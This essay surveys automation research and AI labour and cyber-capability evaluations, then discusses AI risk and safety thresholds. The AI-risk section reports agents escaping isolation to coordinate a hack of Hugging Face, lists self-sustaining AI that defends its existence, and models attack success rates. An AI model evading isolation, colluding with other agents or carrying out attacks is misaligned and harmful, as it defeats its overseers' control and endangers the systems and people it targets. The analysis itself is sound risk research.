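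In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Its autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. One explanation the investigators considered likely is that the crew dialled 33 for an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in the other mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute, several times as steep. A pilot descending by hand cannot make this mistake. The autopilot was better than a pilot at holding a steady descent, but it gave the crew the new task of keeping track of its mode.

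*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related criticism, that comparing people with machines encouraged engineers to make people perform more like machines.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, which should explain how engineers have already divided tasks rather than prescribe how to divide them. By this standard the list does well, since machines did mostly take over routine, repetitive work first. They also object that an engineer can't decide whether to automate a particular function by appealing to cooperation between people and machines. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

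The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The list predicts fairly well which tasks machines take over, while Dekker and Woods ask how people's work changes afterwards. The list does not cover that, but in the 1951 report containing it, Fitts and his colleagues warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose skill in flying by hand, and that a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot decide well in an emergency.

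### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) developed these concerns into a general argument, mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

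Taking over from a machine is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The machine usually fails when something unusual is happening, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than normal.

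Bainbridge considered monitoring no easier. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which overstates the modest decline Mackworth measured. She also argued that even an alert operator faces "an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than he does, since he has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

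In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well 24 people who were not pilots monitored an automatic system. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When it missed a fault, the participant had to step in. For some participants the system caught a constant share of faults, and for the others the share switched between higher and lower every ten minutes. Participants noticed about 33 per cent of the misses when the system's reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all of the misses.

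So the participants could see the faults, but they stopped checking the system when they were busy and it behaved consistently. The experiment probably understates the problem for very reliable machines, because even the better version of this system missed two of every sixteen faults. Professional pilots with more at stake might check more carefully.

Evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation is mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2014 that 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator could still fly well by hand, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4 per cent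 of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the decline.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. These measures cost money, and a company whose system almost never fails will be tempted to skip them. Yet she observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

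### The routine-task model

Fitts's rule does not account for cost. A company may automate a task because a machine is far cheaper, even if people do it slightly better, and may leave another task to people because automating it would cost too much. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane built a model around the falling price of computers.

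They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. The word does not mean dull or frequent. Reading X-rays all day is repetitive, but nobody could write down all the rules for it, so it was non-routine, as were legal writing and managing people. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly were routine. In a simple form of the model, output is:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is the amount of routine work done by people, C is the amount done by computers, N is the amount of non-routine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds R and C because computers can replace people in routine work. It multiplies the sum by non-routine work because each kind of work makes the other more productive.

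If β is 0.5 and a firm uses 100 hours of each kind of work, an extra hour of either adds about 0.5 units of output. If cheap computers then raise routine work to the equivalent of 400 hours, an extra routine hour adds only 0.25 units, and an extra non-routine hour adds 1. Under this model, companies would replace clerks and pay more for analysts and managers. Autor, Levy and Murnane used official descriptions of American occupations from 1960 to 1998 and found that routine work declined most in industries that adopted computers fastest. They estimated that such shifts could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for university graduates between 1970 and 1998.

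According to the model, exact repetition was automated first because programmers could write down the rules, which conventional software then followed without slips. Language models do not need written rules. They can draft a contract or analyse a survey, both non-routine tasks under the model, yet they may leave out a row when copying 500 account numbers. They can avoid this by writing a short program to copy the numbers, but then someone has to check the program.

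Language models also change what the formula predicts about pay. If AI supplies another 300 hours of non-routine work in the example, both kinds of work reach 400 hours. An extra non-routine hour again adds 0.5 units instead of 1, so the analysts lose the advantage that cheap computers gave them. This assumes that AI can fully replace their work. If AI does only some of it, the outcome depends on how the parts of the work fit together.

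### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory of production in 1993. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though most of its thousands of other parts worked. In his model, the value of the product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together:

value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q lies between 0 and 1, so the result cannot exceed the quality of the weakest step. The table gives the result for an insurance report with five steps, four of which a machine takes over.

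| Quality of the machine's four steps | Quality of the person's step | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (before automation) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Once a machine does its steps well, making them almost perfect adds little, while improving the steps left to a worker adds much more. That worker may therefore become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add that she can spend the time she saves on those steps. If she had eight hours for four steps and a machine takes over two, she can spend four hours on each remaining step instead of two. This benefit disappears if the machine takes over those steps too.

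The model assumes that extra quantity cannot make up for poor quality. That is true of a shuttle seal, but a company that needs one good advertisement can generate fifty and use only the good one, provided someone can recognise it.

### More code and less review

Software development is a good test of these ideas because companies have adopted AI quickly and keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

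The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised it by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

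The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

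Human review was the bottleneck, and the company got past it partly by reviewing less. It is unclear whether this was a mistake. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but reversals would not reveal code that works today and that nobody will understand in two years. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in earlier ones, perhaps because older projects depend more on unwritten knowledge.

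Wider evidence on review is less clear. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

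The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows what agents can do when review doesn't slow them down. Directed by one engineer, they moved its 535,496 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read, so the engineer had to rely largely on automatic checks. Such checks suit a port unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The result shows how fast agents can translate code under good conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how well they can decide what to build. Anthropic, which owns Bun, sells coding agents and has an interest in showing what they can do.

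In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures apply to the same developers, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Testing and decisions about what to release may be limiting the number of releases, as the O-ring model would suggest. But developers may also be making larger releases or starting more projects that they never finish. Downloads measure demand, and users don't need twice as many programs just because programs have become easier to write.

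### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents can complete whole jobs. Its 240 projects came from freelancers and included floor plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

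The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the testers also gave agents more help. They raised the spending limit per project from $30 at first to $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Companies have released stronger models since, so 15.8 per cent probably understates what the best agents could do in October 2026.

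Many of the early failures were in execution. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that about 46 per cent of failed projects looked amateurish, 36 per cent were incomplete, 18 per cent had file problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 15 per cent were inconsistent, for example because a house changed shape between views. Some projects failed in several ways. A client would reject a good animation that stops halfway, so even a fairly capable agent can have a low automation rate. If a project had five parts and an agent did each acceptably 69 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent would complete 16 per cent of projects. At 48 per cent per part, it would complete 2.5 per cent.

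This calculation can't be the whole explanation. Longer projects presumably have more parts and should fail more often, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents did not succeed less often on projects that take professionals longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding projects that take people hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. In these projects, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length, unlike in METR's tests, which consist mostly of software tasks.

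Checking the work is a bottleneck too. One architecture project required a bathroom redesign, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, malformed model that did not match it, which an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The testers had adjusted an automated judge to agree with people on older AI models, but it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden failure.

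The index leaves out projects that require physical work or contact with the client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that a high score on such tests wouldn't show that AI can replace a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds. In a newer test of 122 professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model passed 45.9 per cent. The tasks and marking differ from the index's, so the higher figure doesn't show that agents have improved threefold since July.

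AI may also change what clients ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets, more hours and new combinations of skills. That fits Dekker and Woods's view that automation changes work rather than only dividing it. But OpenAI sells AI, and clients with large budgets may be more likely to request it.

### Does automating a job require general intelligence?

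Some jobs do not require general intelligence. Lift operators once stopped the car level with each floor and opened the doors, but buttons, relays and automatic doors replaced nearly all of them. Operators could also chat and give directions, but passengers managed without these services, so the machine did not have to provide them. Companies can often redesign work in this way so that the parts needing human flexibility disappear or pass to customers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler claimed much more broadly that a growing collection of specialised AI services could together do everything a single general system could.

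Narrow systems can replace most of the people doing a job even when they leave some of the work to humans. Suppose an insurance office receives 95 ordinary claims a day, which take 10 minutes each, and five unusual ones, which take 40. The staff need 1,150 minutes to process them all. If software handles all the ordinary claims, the staff need only 200 minutes, so the office can manage with about a sixth of its staff. It may keep more of them if lower prices bring in more claims.

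People who think full automation requires general intelligence point to unusual insurance claims. Handling a forged invoice or a flood that the policy did not anticipate may require knowledge from outside insurance. New kinds of exception also keep appearing, and adding a narrow program for each known kind doesn't help with the next one. Someone also has to notice when the programs' results are inconsistent, which in most offices is an unwritten part of everybody's job.

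The calculation also assumes that the software can identify unusual claims. If it processes a forged invoice like any other, a person has to check every claim. At four minutes a check, the staff would spend 400 minutes checking and another 200 handling the unusual claims, so the saving falls from 83 to 48 per cent. They would also be monitoring a system that is usually right, which people did badly in the 1993 experiment. A narrow system that reliably passes on the cases it cannot handle could therefore replace more workers than a more capable one whose mistakes are hard to distinguish from its correct results.

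Whether narrow systems are enough then depends on how much harm results from refusing a case or getting it wrong. A photo-printing service can refund the occasional bad print, so it can automate the whole job without software that can interpret every complaint. A hospital pharmacy can't undo a fatal dose, so it needs either a machine that can deal with unfamiliar cases or a pharmacist who keeps enough skill to do so.

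## What exact and tireless machines mean for AI risk

Many people who study AI risk worry about large-scale harm, such as a pandemic or a nationwide power cut. They disagree about whether a machine would need general intelligence to cause such harm, and about whether machines' endurance makes it likely or their unreliability over long tasks makes it unlikely.

### Why catastrophe might require general competence

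On one view, superhuman narrow tools are dangerous only in the way other machines are. A payroll program with a wrong tax rate can underpay 50,000 people overnight, but staff can find the fault and pay the difference. Engineers have long managed such risks with testing, safety limits and emergency stops. A catastrophe is harder to cause because people resist it. They disconnect computers, quarantine the sick and look for whoever is responsible. A narrow system cannot adapt to responses its designers did not foresee. Even the best chess program, for example, cannot stop someone from unplugging it.

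In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) argues that the crucial risk is that digital minds could together have more optimization power than humanity, and goals very different from humanity's. Optimization power is his term for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. This is a reason to focus on broader systems, since a database has an exact memory but pursues no goals, and a larger memory does not bring it any closer to this danger.

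However, the harm a narrow system can do depends on what people connect it to. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The system was narrow and its fault was an ordinary engineering one, but it could have led to nuclear war. It is therefore safer to claim that a narrow system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless people have put it in a position to do so.

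### Dangerous systems that could come before AGI

Others think that one dangerous ability is enough to make an AI a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI and note that some could arrive before or after AGI.

| Type | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
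| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to create markedly better AI, without human input |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which of these will come first. Superintelligence and replacement AI need so much breadth that they are unlikely to arrive before AGI. Pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI are more likely to, since a system could attack a power grid without being able to follow a film or remember last week's conversation. But pandemic AI has to produce the pathogen as well as design it, so it would need laboratory equipment or people to work for it.

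In 2022 a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed that a narrow tool can be dangerous. Its software designed molecules and normally penalised toxic ones. When researchers rewarded toxicity instead, the software proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the new molecules, so it is unknown how many would have been as poisonous as predicted. The software could only design molecules. Anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still have had to obtain the materials, make it and avoid arrest.

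This example is compatible with the view that catastrophe requires general competence, because a person can supply the competence that the tool lacks. The added danger then depends on whether the tool does the part of the work that was stopping people from causing harm. A tool that designs poisons adds a great deal of danger if design was the main obstacle, but little if the poisons are still hard to make.

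The most capable AI systems for cyberattacks have been general-purpose language models, which can also write essays and do mathematics. Nobody has published their scores on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it is unclear whether these models should count as dangerous systems that came before AGI.

### How speed and copying multiply ability

Tirelessness and exact memory matter more in a system that already has some general ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system in many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people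 can do things that other animals cannot.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, explains that each form of superintelligence is suited to different tasks. Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. He also expects digital minds to have better hardware, with components ten million times faster than neurons. They would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a program may need a huge number of operations for a single thought.

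Sotala shows how small advantages add up. A mind that works 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month every year, and one that never gets bored or tired gains even more. Copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it, whereas raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years by the estimates he cites, before any further training. Copies with the same goals might also cooperate without the conflicts of interest that divide groups of people, and one that learned a skill could pass it on to the rest.

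How much copying helps depends on how far the work can be divided. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, in which f is the share of the work that n processors can do at the same time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 95 per cent of a project can be divided among 1,000 copies of an AI, the project goes about 20 times faster. If only half can be divided, it goes slightly less than twice as fast. Science may be difficult to divide. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claims that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 or more between 1800 and 2000, because the scientific community cannot absorb so much work. Another replies that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either explanation suggests that a thousand times as many researchers would make much less than a thousand times the progress. But a thousand copies could attack a thousand companies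 at once, since these attacks do not depend on one another.

There is already some evidence of machines working together on this scale. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and many of them used it to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

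Sotala calls it an open question how far digital minds could realise these advantages. Most of the advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify, which language models are not. Copying cannot create an ability the original lacks, so a million copies of a payroll program can still only do payroll. Exact copies also share the original's blind spots.

### Why unreliability may limit the danger

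Skeptics of present systems point out that a large attack takes many steps, and over those steps small errors compound and agents can lose track of their goal. A human attacker can notice that a plan has gone wrong and start again, but an agent acting alone may build on a mistake for days, or alert the defenders with one wrong command.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how well models carry out long cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports tests on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best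 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A model that succeeds at only three tasks in ten could still be a serious threat, just as a burglar who got into three houses out of ten would be a serious problem. The view that such a model is not much of a threat by itself treats it like a contractor, who would soon be out of work with that record.

### When failed attempts are cheap

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability q, and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

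P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At the rate AISI measured in April, an attacker who made ten attempts would get in at least once about 97 per cent of the time. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, three attempts would give an attacker almost the same chance of getting in as ten had a month earlier.

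These rates are rough because they come from so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and at 7 per cent, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time. The rise from three successes to six could also be luck. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

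Endurance is very valuable to an attacker who can save progress, but of little use if every mistake means starting again. A 32-step attack with a 30 per cent chance of success implies a step accuracy of about 96.3 per cent, if all the steps are equally hard. At that accuracy, a 320-step attack would succeed about six times in a million, and ten attempts would hardly help. But if the attack were split into ten stages of 32 steps, and the attacker could try each stage up to ten times without losing earlier progress, each stage would have about a 97 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all ten would be roughly 75 per cent.

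### Independence, detection and cost

The calculation for ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts often fail for the same reason. Suppose each of a model's attempts has a 60 per cent chance of success on half of all company networks and no chance on the other half. The model's average success rate is 30 per cent, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen network would produce at least one success only about 50 per cent of the time, not the 97 per cent calculated by assuming independence. All ten of AISI's attempts were on the same network, so they don't show how many other networks a model could defeat, only how often it can defeat that one.

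AISI's results also suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If every step had the same chance of failure and the model had to do them in order, it would have completed about 18 steps on average instead of 22. So it probably failed mostly at a few difficult points late in the attack, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. A model that gets stuck because it lacks some particular knowledge may stay stuck however often it tries. An attacker could improve the odds by using different models, which should be less likely to fail at the same points.

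Detection can matter even more. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these things happens succeeds with probability:

S = q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

If q is 30 per cent and defenders notice one failure in ten, the attacker eventually succeeds 81 per cent of the time. If they notice half of all failures, the figure falls to 46 per cent, and if they notice nine in ten, it falls to 32 per cent, barely better than a single attempt. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts, so d was zero. Real defenders might also repair the weakness they discovered, which would reduce q for every later attacker. But their staff have to notice the alert first, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

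An attacker can make more attempts when each failure uses up less money, time and material. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, one success takes 1/q attempts on average, so at $200 per attempt and a 2 per cent success rate, a success costs an average of $10,000. A criminal gang could easily pay that for access to a large company. A failed experiment with a pathogen, however, can use up weeks of work and materials that are hard to obtain without attracting attention. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. Trying a stolen password shows whether it works, but ten different versions of a company's financial accounts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which is correct.

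### A harder test in December 2026

AISI then built a more secure network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a route for attackers. It took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models defeated it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

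GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Given its 12 successes, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent, so it hardly needed repeated attempts on this network.

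This is strong evidence against the view that unreliability keeps current models from carrying out long attacks unaided. A model is very unlikely to produce 73 million tokens without a mistake. According to Help Net Security, the models formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They could therefore find many of their errors and try something else, so one error did not have to ruin the whole attack.

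The test still left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, there was no security team, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not show a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

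However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), since larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. The article also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't specify how much of the work AI did without human help. The argument from unreliability is now strongest for attacks that last weeks, face alert defenders or require physical work, because AISI's tests include none of these.

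### AGI thresholds and capability thresholds

Regulators and companies could wait to apply stricter safety rules until a system reaches AGI or some other level of general ability. The best argument for such a threshold is that nobody can list in advance everything a general system might do. A company might test for help with pathogens and cyberattacks and overlook a danger that arises from combining persuasion, fraud and planning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI add that even a system that follows human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). That danger would come from the system's general level of ability, so a test for one skill might miss it.

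Rules that apply only once a model reaches AGI have two serious weaknesses. Researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so a company could choose a definition that its model does not meet. And if cyberwarfare AI or pandemic AI arrives before AGI, the rules would come too late.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie capability thresholds to particular dangers. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these categories needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools and access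 can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI before tightening its safeguards.

These thresholds depend on good tests, and tests can become outdated quickly. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy proved wrong within the year. AISI's May results came from a later version of a model it had already tested, so testing only new releases would have missed the change. Companies also set most thresholds themselves and judge whether their own models have crossed them. In August 2026, OpenAI was already rewriting its framework because Astra had come close to the critical level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

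In practice, safety rules increasingly combine both approaches. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold covers general models without requiring a definition of AGI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. The company also keeps models off the live internet during training, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

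By the start of December, OpenAI had proposed that the whole industry adopt a series of general thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, and that there would also be adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

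perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)), with the sum running over all N tokens

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

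A general measure like perplexity seems most useful for deciding when a model needs thorough testing. Tests for particular dangers would then show which safeguards it needs. But a model's perplexity is the same whether a company runs one copy for a minute or a thousand copies for a week. If copying, endurance and easy retries increase the danger, safety rules also have to account for how many copies run, for how long, and with which tools.
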